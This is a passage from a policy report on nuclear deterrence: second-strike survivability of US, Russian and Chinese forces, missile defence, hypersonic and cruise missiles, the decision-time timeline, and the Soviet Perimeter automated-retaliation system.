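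Massa and Marine (2025), in *A five-pillar plan to deter strategic attacks*, describe two ways this could threaten American retaliation. Russia and China might attempt a disarming attack together, or one might attack after the United States had already fought a limited nuclear exchange with the other. Massa and Marine consider both improbable but very dangerous. Greg Weaver, in his paper in Weaver and Woolf (2024), *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment*, concluded that the United States may need more deployed warheads than the 1,550 that New START allowed, as well as a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile.

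In the worked example, a second attacker does little extra damage. More warheads help most against targets whose positions the attacker already knows, and they don't help to find submarines. If Russia and China together could aim two warheads at each silo instead of one, silo survival might fall from 10 to 1 per cent, and the United States would deliver 29 fewer warheads than the original 518. Fighting the two opponents in turn would weaken US retaliation more. If the United States had already fired 200 of its 600 warheads at sea, a surprise attack by the other opponent would leave 440 warheads, of which about 356 would arrive.

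China is also some way from being able to join such an attack. According to the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, destroying the American silos would take a precisely coordinated strike with hundreds of accurate warheads, and only Russia could attempt one. China might be able to do so with the 1,000 or more warheads the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030, but not with the few dozen it now appears to deploy.

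In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton judges that enough American weapons would survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage on any plausible combination of adversaries. He thinks this will remain true without a build-up if the United States modernises its forces sensibly. He attributes the demand for more warheads to counterforce targeting, in which every launcher that China or Russia builds becomes another target.

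Aiming two American warheads at each of China's 350 or so new silos could take up to 700 of the roughly 1,600 warheads that Bowen counts in the deployed American force. Advocates of expansion would deploy enough stored warheads to bring the total to well over 2,000 or 2,500. The main purpose would be damage limitation, which means destroying enemy weapons before the enemy can use them. The added warheads would do little to help American weapons survive. Damage limitation and survivability are easy to confuse, partly because American planners pursue both. Another Atlantic Council analysis lists them both among the country's requirements.

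Supporters of damage limitation hope that it makes American promises to defend allies more believable, since a president who could limit the enemy's retaliation might be more willing to risk nuclear war. Bowen doubts this, because even after a fairly successful strike, the enemy could still hit American cities with several warheads. Extra American warheads would also do little against mobile missiles, and Russia and China would probably respond by building more weapons. Acton proposes that the United States stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and national leaders, and target only conventional forces and war industry. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, also think that new targeting principles could avert an arms race, but they suggest reconsidering the ban on deliberately targeting civilians, a step Acton's plan would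 not require.

In their joint study, Adam Mount raises the possibility that there is no "two nuclear peer problem" of the kind usually described, and Hans Kristensen argues that China should not count as a peer. Two opponents would still strain the United States, because a president at war with one would have to hold back warheads for the other, and conventional forces might not be enough to fight both. But nobody in this debate has shown that Russia and China together could prevent the United States from retaliating.

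### Accuracy, sensors and mobile missiles

Lieber and Press argued in the journal *International Security* in 2017 that technology has made all nuclear forces easier to destroy, and they summarised the argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Countries have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them. Lieber and Press argued that accurate missiles can destroy hardened weapons, that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and that cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

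They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent, because submarines could determine their own position more accurately and their missiles had better guidance. If each warhead has an independent chance of success, firing two at each silo would have left about 83 per cent of the silos intact in 1985, but only 1 per cent in 2017, or about two silos out of 200. A country that waits until after an attack to retaliate can therefore no longer count on its silos surviving, although it could still launch the missiles on warning.

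Hidden weapons are harder to destroy. A mobile missile sits on a large vehicle that can leave its base in a crisis. To destroy the missile, an attacker must see, recognise and track the vehicle, then hit it before it moves. Fetter and Sankaran examined each of these steps.

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have about 30 per cent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather for 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found only 64 hours in the year when a satellite could have photographed all four. Radar works at night and through cloud, but used to be very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 military radar satellites would cost between $66 billion and $95 billion over 20 years. Those satellites could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

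Cost is now less of an obstacle. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could, so constant coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. A constellation of that size is no longer unrealistic, since SpaceX already had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites by April 2024.

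The attacker's software would then have to pick out the right vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose carrier looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, and there were hundreds of thousands of those on Soviet roads. According to Bowen, China has built decoy launchers and can cover real ones to weaken their radar reflection. A country may also keep its best deceptions for wartime, so software that performs well in peacetime could fail when they are first used.

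Even a mobile launcher in plain view is hard to hit, because it can move during the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range missile takes to arrive. American missiles cannot receive a new target after launch, and their warheads cannot manoeuvre once released. The attacker could instead bombard every place the launcher might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could use several roads or drive off-road. Attacking 50 launchers of the second kind with 36 warheads each would take 1,800 warheads, slightly more than the United States deploys.

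Despite these obstacles, mobile missiles can still be vulnerable. Most are easy targets while they sit in their garrisons, and an attacker who saw them preparing to leave might feel pressure to strike at once. The American failure to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991 may also be a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear weapons. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an argument by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that the stakes and the available intelligence would be very different. Fetter and Sankaran still expect a capable country to be able to hide its launchers, but they are less sure that its government would rely on hiding alone rather than also build more weapons.

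### Submarines and artificial intelligence

The American result in the worked example depends most on submarines, so the claim that sensors will soon expose them is the most serious one for the United States. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, thinks this is unlikely to happen for at least 20 years. Sound is the best clue to a submarine's position, and submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

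A searcher with more sensitive equipment soon has to deal with false alarms. Searching a large area of ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. If the software reacts to weaker signals, its users get more false alarms than they can handle, but if it reacts only to stronger ones, it misses submarines. The submarine may also move into water that the searcher has already checked. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, can find a quiet submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulses from much further away than the searcher can detect it.

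Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the technologies that analysts most often name as threats to submarines. Only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar, seemed able to improve detection, and Sanchez expects the gains to be incremental. In a talk on the same research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez said that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what now limits detection, while lasers and satellites would need implausibly large advances. Fetter and Sankaran reach a similar conclusion about radar satellites. A fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look, but a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves.

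However, there is some evidence that missile submarines can be tracked. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer network of sensors that China is building from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during an anti-submarine exercise near Vladivostok.

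Stefanick replies that sensors are easiest to install and defend near home, where they protect a country's own submarines more than they threaten distant ones. China's network could make the western Pacific dangerous for American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines. But American missile submarines can stay away from it, since they have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in.

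AI could also threaten a nuclear force by speeding up many kinds of military research at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* sets out what a country with a large lead in AI would have to do to disarm a rival: find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy all its silos, and intercept whatever remained. In the formula, the surviving share must be close to zero for every kind of launcher, or defences must make up the difference. In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the national security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI could not give any country total dominance while its rivals kept a secure second strike.

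Forecasts that submarines will be safe for decades assume that research continues at roughly its normal pace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could bring discoveries faster than governments can rebuild their forces. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Sudden exposure of the whole fleet still looks unlikely, because the limits on detection that Stefanick describes come from noise in the sea, which better software cannot remove. But if it happened, the navy could not replace its submarines in time.

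### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Even a limited missile defence could matter after a first strike. Acton notes that Beijing and Moscow both fear American interceptors could "mop up" the missiles that survived an American attack. The danger depends heavily on how many warheads the attacked country can still launch. In the worked example, a defence that can stop 50 warheads would let through 526 of the 576 launched by the larger force, but only 4 of the 54 launched by the smaller force if 20 per cent of it survives. If only 5 per cent survives, none would arrive.

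For years the United States told Russia that its missile defences were meant only to counter North Korea and Iran. The Moscow Times (2025) called the planned Golden Dome shield an "epochal change" because its stated purpose includes stopping attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" states, meaning Russia and China. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* reports that a Chinese analyst saw this as a new degree of hostility, and that Russian officials fear the combination of American defences and long-range conventional missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* reports that Russia and China issued a joint statement in May 2025 accusing the United States of trying to undermine their ability to retaliate.

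It is doubtful that Golden Dome could do so. Interceptors can attack a missile in three phases of its flight. In the first, while the engine burns, the missile is bright and still carries all its warheads, but this phase lasts only three to five minutes and takes place deep inside enemy territory or over the open sea. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that nobody had proposed a workable way to intercept missiles from the interior of Russia or China in this phase. Golden Dome would try to do so with interceptors in orbit, but it would need a great many because each would pass over the launch area only briefly. In the middle phase, the warheads coast through space, where existing American interceptors can engage them but cannot reach hypersonic gliders, which fly lower. In the final phase, near the target, defences can protect only small areas.

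Supporters argue that missile defences could strengthen America's ability to retaliate. An Atlantic Council essay in favour of Golden Dome lists a guaranteed second strike among the system's aims. The argument is most convincing for short-range interceptors around silos and bomber bases, because these would protect American weapons without shielding American cities from a Chinese or Russian reply. Schelling drew the same distinction between protecting weapons and protecting people. Another Atlantic Council analysis opposes a comprehensive shield, arguing that it would increase the risk of nuclear war and drive adversaries to build more weapons. *Missile Defense Reimagined* argues that Golden Dome may offer limited protection against smaller states but could upset the balance with Russia and China unless the United States deploys it with restraint.

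CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* reasonably argues that neither Russia nor China is likely to start a nuclear war because the United States has decided to build a missile shield, but that they may build weapons to get around it. They can start building them long before anyone knows how well Golden Dome works, so the shield could set off an arms race even if it never becomes effective.

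### How Russia and China have responded

Russia began looking for ways round American missile defences well before Golden Dome. In 2018 President Putin announced several new nuclear weapons designed to evade them. One was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Missile interceptors cannot stop it because it stays underwater. Russia has a very large submarine, the Belgorod, to launch it. Another was Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that should have enough range to fly low and approach from directions American defences do not cover. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists both among the exotic systems Russia is developing to circumvent missile defences.

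Poseidon and Burevestnik raise the share of warheads that would get through defences, but they do less to raise the share that would survive a first strike, since a submarine in port is exposed whatever it carries. Both are much slower than ballistic missiles, taking hours or longer to arrive, so they are poorly suited to a disarming surprise attack but can still be used to retaliate. Russia does not need either weapon to overwhelm a defence that can stop only a few dozen warheads. They make more sense as a precaution against a far larger defence.

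China has mainly responded by building more launchers. Satellites can photograph its silos and accurate warheads can destroy them, but each silo forces the attacker to use up weapons. If the United States could not tell which of the 320 desert silos were full and aimed two warheads at each, it would use 640 warheads to destroy the 150 that Kristensen and colleagues assign to them. China would still lose the missiles unless it launched them on warning, and CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. The silos therefore increase the number of warheads needed for a first strike without adding many Chinese weapons that would survive it.

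China probably didn't build the silos only to help its nuclear force survive a first strike. CSIS notes that other experts attribute them to a desire for great-power status or even nuclear superiority. Mobile missiles or quieter submarines would have protected the force better, but they take longer to develop.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Until recently, the threat to nuclear forces came mainly from other nuclear weapons. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has none, attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers at their bases. Its security service had spent 18 months preparing the operation, known as Spider Web, and launched small drones from cargo trucks hidden inside Russia. According to CSIS, the drones hit 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. CSIS also cites expert estimates that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers.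 That high-end figure includes damaged aircraft and excludes bombers that were already unfit to fly. SIPRI still listed 60 Russian long-range bombers in 2026.

The attack barely weakened Russia's ability to retaliate, since bombers parked in the open would not survive a nuclear surprise attack anyway. But it showed that cheap drones can destroy aircraft that Russia will struggle to replace. The United States also has little protection for its bombers on the ground.

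Later in June 2025 Israel hunted Iran's mobile missile launchers. It had gathered intelligence for years and smuggled drones into the country. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 conventional missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the next. Israel had advantages that the United States could not expect against China. CSIS warns that American cruise missiles cannot reach the silo fields deep inside China, that the United States might run short of them during a war, and that American aircraft might not control the skies over the launchers. Even with its advantages, Israel left about two thirds of Iran's launchers intact by its own count, and a nuclear power would need only a small fraction of that number to retaliate.

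Conventional attacks can also be dangerous when nobody intends to disarm a nuclear power. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, warns that sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons together may put mobile nuclear forces at risk without any use of nuclear weapons. A government under such an attack would have to guess whether a nuclear strike was coming next. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war stayed conventional, as the war in Ukraine has, so such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear use, though two cases are too few to show that they are safe.

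### The outlook for each country

**The United States** has the most secure ability to retaliate of the three. It keeps a higher share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and Stefanick considers those submarines extremely difficult to detect. Its silos are vulnerable, but it does not depend on them. The worked example suggests that damage to the command system is a greater danger than losing silos or facing a second large opponent. Another concern is that the navy must keep its ageing submarines in service for longer, because the first Columbia-class submarine will arrive about 18 months late, in 2028 or 2029, and the last only around 2040.

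**Russia** can also expect to retaliate, though with a smaller margin. Its submarines mostly stay in protected waters near its coasts, where aircraft, ships and shore-based defences can threaten American forces hunting them. The newest Russian submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, and the United States has about 50 attack submarines for all its tasks, down from 96 in 1985. Russia's mobile missiles are also hard to find once they have left their bases. Suppose only 10 per cent of the roughly 1,600 warheads on Russian missiles survived. If 90 per cent of those could again be launched, and 90 per cent of the launched warheads got past defences, about 130 would arrive. Russia's fears about American defences are more plausible for the 2030s and beyond than for today.

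**China** is the least certain of the three to be able to retaliate, although its position is improving. Using a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, CSIS estimated that none of China's present silos would survive an American nuclear strike. Even if China fills its new silos over the next decade, only two or three of the missiles in them would survive. Mobile missiles would do badly in a surprise attack. If China were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Supporters of stronger American missile defences hope to intercept a retaliation of about this size.

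These results depend on assumptions about American intelligence that nobody outside government can check. Massa and Marine believe that China has significantly improved the survivability of its force. Experts disagree about China's submarines. CSIS describes them as far noisier than American and Russian ones, while a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were "not so loud" that the navy could be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. A strike on China would also use so many American warheads that too few might remain to deter Russia. These uncertainties give China some deterrence even with a vulnerable force, because a president would have to accept them before ordering a first strike.

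China's leaders still have more reason than their American or Russian counterparts to doubt that enough of their nuclear forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. That doubt could affect how they use automation. Horowitz (2026) expects that the less confident nuclear-armed states are in their second strike, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation "at machine speed".

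## Is the time to decide on a launch shrinking?

Lowther and McGiffin based their case for an automated response on "attack-time compression", by which they meant the shrinking time leaders have to detect an attack, decide and give orders. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are now cutting it further, perhaps until a president can no longer respond in time.

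The new weapons affect a president's launch decision in different ways. A weapon can shorten the time a president has to decide by flying faster or by staying undetected for longer. It can also leave that time unchanged but keep its target uncertain, so the president has less information.

### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer, estimates minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. The middle column below gives those estimates for land-based missiles. The right-hand column applies the same pace to a submarine-launched missile that reaches Washington in 15 minutes, and assumes that the Pentagon must send the launch order before the warhead lands. All times are in minutes after the Russian launch.

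| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | 4 | 4 |
| Officers call the president and advisers into a conference | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| Ground radars confirm the attack | 10–15 | Depends on launch point |
| **President deliberates** | **10–17** | **10–12** |
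| President gives the order and proves his identity | 17–17.5 | 12–12.5 |
| Pentagon sends the order | 18–20 | 13–15 |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 15–17 |
| American land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 17–22 |
| Russian warheads begin to land | 27–30 | 15 |

Blair's timeline gives the president about seven minutes to deliberate. The Congressional Research Service reaches the better-known figure of "less than 10 minutes" in a similar way. It subtracts the time needed for the steps before and after the decision from a missile flight of about 30 minutes, and credits the result to unnamed analysts. Blair had earlier put the limit at 10 minutes, according to The Japan Times (2017).

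Other estimates vary widely. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by Lewis, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide. An article in War on the Rocks allows five minutes for the launch sequence and 25 for everything else, while NTI estimates 18 to 28 minutes. The larger figures include the time needed to detect the attack, assess it and reach the president, so they do not contradict the smaller ones.

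Estimates of the time available for the decision range from two to ten minutes, although all assume the same half-hour flight. The time left therefore depends heavily on how quickly people work. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, in both exercises and real events. A five-minute delay in reaching the president would reduce the time to decide by as much as a missile arriving five minutes sooner.

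### Submarines close to the coast

If a warhead launched from a submarine takes 15 minutes to arrive, the president has two minutes to deliberate, and the launch order goes out just as the warhead lands. If the submarine were close enough for a ten-minute flight, the warhead would land as the briefing ended.

American planners have known about this problem for more than half a century. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military response to a possible Soviet submarine attack on the silos (extracts in National Security Archive, 2019).

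The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) put the flight time of one Soviet submarine missile at about 13 minutes over 2,300 kilometres, its shortest practical range. On a depressed trajectory, which is flatter than usual, a missile could in theory arrive in less than ten. The agency doubted that the Soviet Union would try this, because the missiles would have needed new guidance and their warheads could not have withstood the extra heat. A submarine with 12 missiles also took four or five minutes to fire them all, and bringing many submarines close to the coast would have risked discovery. The agency thought Moscow was more likely to move a few submarines closer and fire their missiles on ordinary trajectories.

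Ten years later, Gronlund and Wright (1992) were less reassuring in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*. They calculated that existing American and former Soviet submarine missiles could fly depressed trajectories against bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away. Hitting hardened targets such as silos this way would have required a manoeuvring warhead, so such attacks most endangered bombers, command centres and political leaders.

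An attacker would also struggle to surprise both Washington and the silos. If it launched all its missiles at once, those from submarines would hit Washington about 15 minutes before the land-based ones reached the silos, and whoever inherited the president's authority might still have time to launch. If it timed the warheads to land together, the land-based missiles would reveal the attack about 15 minutes before the submarines fired.

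### Hypersonic glide vehicles

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound. A hypersonic glide vehicle, such as Russia's Avangard, rides into space on a large rocket, re-enters the atmosphere and steers as it glides to its target. Long-range ballistic missiles use similar rockets and already fly about as fast.

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) uses computer simulations to compare a glider with a ballistic warhead of the same weight, launched on the same rocket. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived slightly sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc, but later than one on a depressed trajectory. The glider takes a shorter path, but air resistance slows it. If it begins its glide at 6 kilometres a second, it loses half its speed over the next 6,000 kilometres.

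Satellites would detect the launch of a hypersonic glider as easily as a ballistic missile launch. They could also track the glider itself, because friction heats its surface to well over 1,000 degrees. Tracy and Wright calculated that America's older warning satellites could detect such a glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three quarters of its maximum range. The newer ones could probably detect it for almost the whole glide. Ground radars would detect it much later than a ballistic warhead. The warhead climbs more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth, while the glider stays below about 50, so the Earth's curve hides the glider until it is a few hundred kilometres from the radar.

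Tracy and Wright concluded that gliders are unlikely to shorten a country's response time by much. They are persuasive about the first alarm, but late radar detection would still matter. In Blair's timeline, radar confirms an attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is deliberating. Radar would detect a glider only in the last few minutes of its flight, too late to decide to launch the silo missiles. Without radar confirmation, the president might have to choose between acting on satellite data alone and waiting too long to save those missiles.

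Gliders also make the target less certain. Near the end of its flight, a glider may become too cool for satellites to follow. By then it has slowed so much that it can reach only an area about the size of Pennsylvania, according to Tracy and Wright. Officers could still be unsure whether it was heading for a city or a military base.

Tracy and Wright's results depend on the glider they modelled, an American test vehicle called the HTV-2. Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether a design that last flew in 2011 is a good guide to newer weapons. It also noted that Tracy and Wright accept that better designs would significantly change their calculations.

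### Testing the six-minute figure

A hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that burns fuel with oxygen from the air. A rocket first brings it up to speed, and it then flies at an altitude of around 20 kilometres. Lowther and McGiffin quote Rich Moore, a RAND Corporation engineer, as saying that such a missile may take six minutes from launch to impact.

A missile's flight time means little without the distance it covers. *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024) cites an American programme manager who expected a hypersonic cruise missile to travel 900 to 1,100 kilometres in 10 to 12 minutes. At that speed it would cover about 550 kilometres in six minutes. Russia's Zircon, which can be fired from ships, submarines and ground launchers, reportedly has a range of about 400 kilometres and would cover that in four or five minutes.

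Six minutes is therefore realistic for a launch from a few hundred kilometres away. Washington is roughly 200 kilometres from the open Atlantic, so a submarine armed with Zircon would have to come within about 200 kilometres of the coast to hit the city. The missile could not reach the American silos, which are much further inland. Wright and Tracy also found that hypersonic cruise missiles take longer to cover a given distance than gliders or ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads. A submarine that close could attack faster with a ballistic missile.

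Satellites might have more trouble following the cruise missile. It flies at about 1.5 kilometres a second, slightly below the speed at which Tracy and Wright expected their glider to become too dim for the newer satellites. The comparison is rough because the missile's engine exhaust would add heat. Cone (2019), in *Assessing the Influence of Hypersonic Weapons on Deterrence*, a collection of papers by US Air Force officers, suggests that satellites could give perhaps 30 minutes' warning of gliders and up to 15 of hypersonic cruise missiles, though a six-minute flight would allow six minutes at most.

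Lowther and McGiffin also write that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to make a decision. This is the time to decide, which is separate from a missile's six-minute flight time. It is close to the seven minutes Blair allows for an attack with ordinary land-based missiles, so it does not depend on any new weapon. If a missile arrived in six minutes, the president would have no time to decide, because Blair expects officers to need four to nine minutes just to reach the president and set up the conference.

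### Stealthy cruise missiles

Most cruise missiles are not much faster than an airliner, and one that covers 15 kilometres a minute needs more than an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres. But they fly low, can follow valleys and indirect routes, and have shapes and materials that reflect little radar energy. They also lack the large rocket that warning satellites detect. Blair thinks that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected all the way to their targets.

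Stealthy cruise missiles are thus better evidence for Lowther and McGiffin's concern about warning than hypersonic missiles are. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues agreed that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons could reduce the time available. They noted that in 2015 the United States had suspended an airborne radar programme designed to spot cruise missiles, and they expected a replacement to take many years.

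Faster decisions by a president or a computer would not help against an attack that no sensor detects. Better radar would help, as would forces and commanders able to survive the first explosions. A few cruise missiles aimed at Washington are a more plausible danger than an attack on all the American silos, which would be hard to hide because it would involve hundreds of cruise missiles flying over land for an hour or more.

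### Orbital bombardment

An orbital bombardment weapon enters a low orbit and brakes before it completes a full orbit of the Earth. The Soviet Union tested such weapons during the Cold War. China flew one in summer 2021 that combined a partial orbit with a manoeuvring hypersonic vehicle, according to a 2022 commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

The weapon's advantage is that it can come from any direction. American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and on both US coasts mostly face north and out to sea, so a weapon approaching over the South Pole could avoid many of them. But the southern route from China to the United States is about 29,000 kilometres, which takes roughly an hour at orbital speed, twice as long as a normal missile flight.

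Satellites would detect the launch of an orbital weapon, so the first alarm could come an hour before impact. Officers might not recognise it as an attack, though, because it could look like an ordinary satellite launch. They would not know the target until the weapon left orbit. Orbital bombardment can therefore leave less time once officers are sure that an attack is under way, even though the flight is longer.

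### Attacks on the warning system

Losing the warning satellites could shorten a president's decision time more than any of these missiles would. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a land-based missile after one minute and radars detect it after 10 to 15. If the first alarm came from radar and officers then worked at the same pace, they would finish briefing the president between minutes 19 and 24, after the minute-17 deadline for launching the silo missiles.

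The Hudson Institute commentary warns that China and Russia could disrupt, deceive or destroy American satellites. In January 2022, a Chinese satellite used a grappling arm to tow a broken one out of its orbit, about 22,000 miles above the Earth. Some American warning satellites operate at a similar height. The commentary overstates the danger when it concludes that such attacks would leave the United States "blind" to incoming missiles, because the radars would still work and the sudden loss of several warning satellites would itself put American forces on alert.

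An enemy might also attack the satellites for reasons unrelated to a nuclear strike. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 rulebook for American missile warning. The same satellites and ground stations warn the president of nuclear attack and warn troops abroad of shorter-range missiles. An enemy in a regional war could attack them to protect its conventional missiles and, perhaps unintentionally, weaken America's nuclear warning.

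The rulebook also shows that commanders in a regional war accept more false reports in order to get the fastest possible warning, because missiles arrive so quickly. But warning of an attack on the United States itself must be "unambiguous". If weapons with very short flight times became the main threat to the country, officers would face pressure to relax that standard.

New satellites could restore some of the lost warning by supplying some of the confirmation that radars can't provide against gliders. The United States is developing infrared sensors in space that may be able to track manoeuvring hypersonic weapons. Fetter and Sankaran suggest spreading them across a large constellation, which would make them harder to destroy. The sensors would do little to speed up the first alarm for ballistic missiles, which already comes within about a minute.

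### Who needs the minutes most?

A country that can ride out an attack does not have to decide before the weapons land. Chambers and colleagues found that the time pressure on a president would come mainly from the land-based missiles, which cannot move out of danger. Bombers can take off if they have enough warning, and submarines at sea are hard to find. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time the first warheads have landed.

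In the earlier worked example, about 518 American warheads would reach their targets if the United States waited out the attack before retaliating, and about 810 would if it launched all 400 silo warheads in time. A quick decision would add to an already devastating retaliation. Chambers and colleagues report that successive American administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch before impact, although they want to keep the option because it makes an attacker's planning harder.

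An attack on the leadership is different, since submarines cannot retaliate without an order. Chambers and colleagues call it the most worrying threat to decision time. A president who doubted that the command system would survive might feel pressure to order a launch at once, however safe the submarines were. This risk is the strongest part of Lowther and McGiffin's argument, but it has more to do with whether the command system would survive than with how fast missiles travel.

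Russia has more reason than the United States to worry about short warning. The American physicist Postol (2022) estimated that Russian leaders would have only seven or eight minutes of radar warning of an attack by American Trident submarine missiles, a quarter to a third of what American leaders would have. At the pace Blair describes, the warheads would land before officers had finished briefing the Russian president on the options. China has few warning satellites and many vulnerable silos, and its move towards launching on warning will make it more dependent on how many minutes of warning it gets.

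Lowther and McGiffin considered, as one alternative to automation, stationing American missiles near an adversary's borders or coasts so that its leaders would also have less time to decide and might agree to arms control. Schelling's work on warning systems suggests that this would be seriously risky, because Russia or China could respond hurriedly to a false alarm by launching a nuclear attack on the United States.

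## How much of nuclear command is already automated?

The Soviet Union is the country known to have come closest to automating nuclear retaliation. In the 1970s and 1980s it developed Perimeter, a backup system for sending launch orders after an American attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Russia still has it. Western writers usually call the whole system the "Dead Hand", but some Soviet officials used that name only for an automatic trigger, and they disagreed about whether anyone had ever built one.

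### How Perimeter works

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that leaders first had to send a "preliminary command" to open the channels that would carry a launch order. After a warning of attack, a duty officer would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the body that directs the armed forces. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from terminals known as nuclear suitcases.

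The preliminary command authorised at least one reserve command post to issue a launch order later, if the post confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. Sensors measured light, radioactivity and pressure to detect nuclear explosions. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired* magazine, told KPBS (2009) that the system would then try to contact the military leadership. If it got through, it would shut itself off, because living commanders could give the order themselves.

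If nobody answered, the next step was to fire the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that they would fly over the missile fields for 30 minutes and transmit launch orders directly to the missiles, which would fire without any action by their local crews. The command rockets sat in silos built to withstand more than twice the pressure required of ordinary Soviet missile silos.

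The Soviet Union rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

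### Who decides once contact is lost?

Accounts of Perimeter differ most over what happens in the reserve command post. In Thompson's version, the system hands the power to launch to "some junior official in a bunker". The journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand* (2009), gave a similar account in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). He described three or four duty officers in a buried, globe-shaped shelter who would act only if the leadership had given permission in advance, contact had failed and nuclear weapons had exploded. This arrangement is a form of predelegation that also relies on instruments.

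In Blair's account, people had much less to do. He said that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest of the system was fully automated, including the step that formed the launch order. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed important details. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible. The claim has persisted in policy writing, and RAND has described Dead Hand as an automated system that needs no real-time commands from national leaders.

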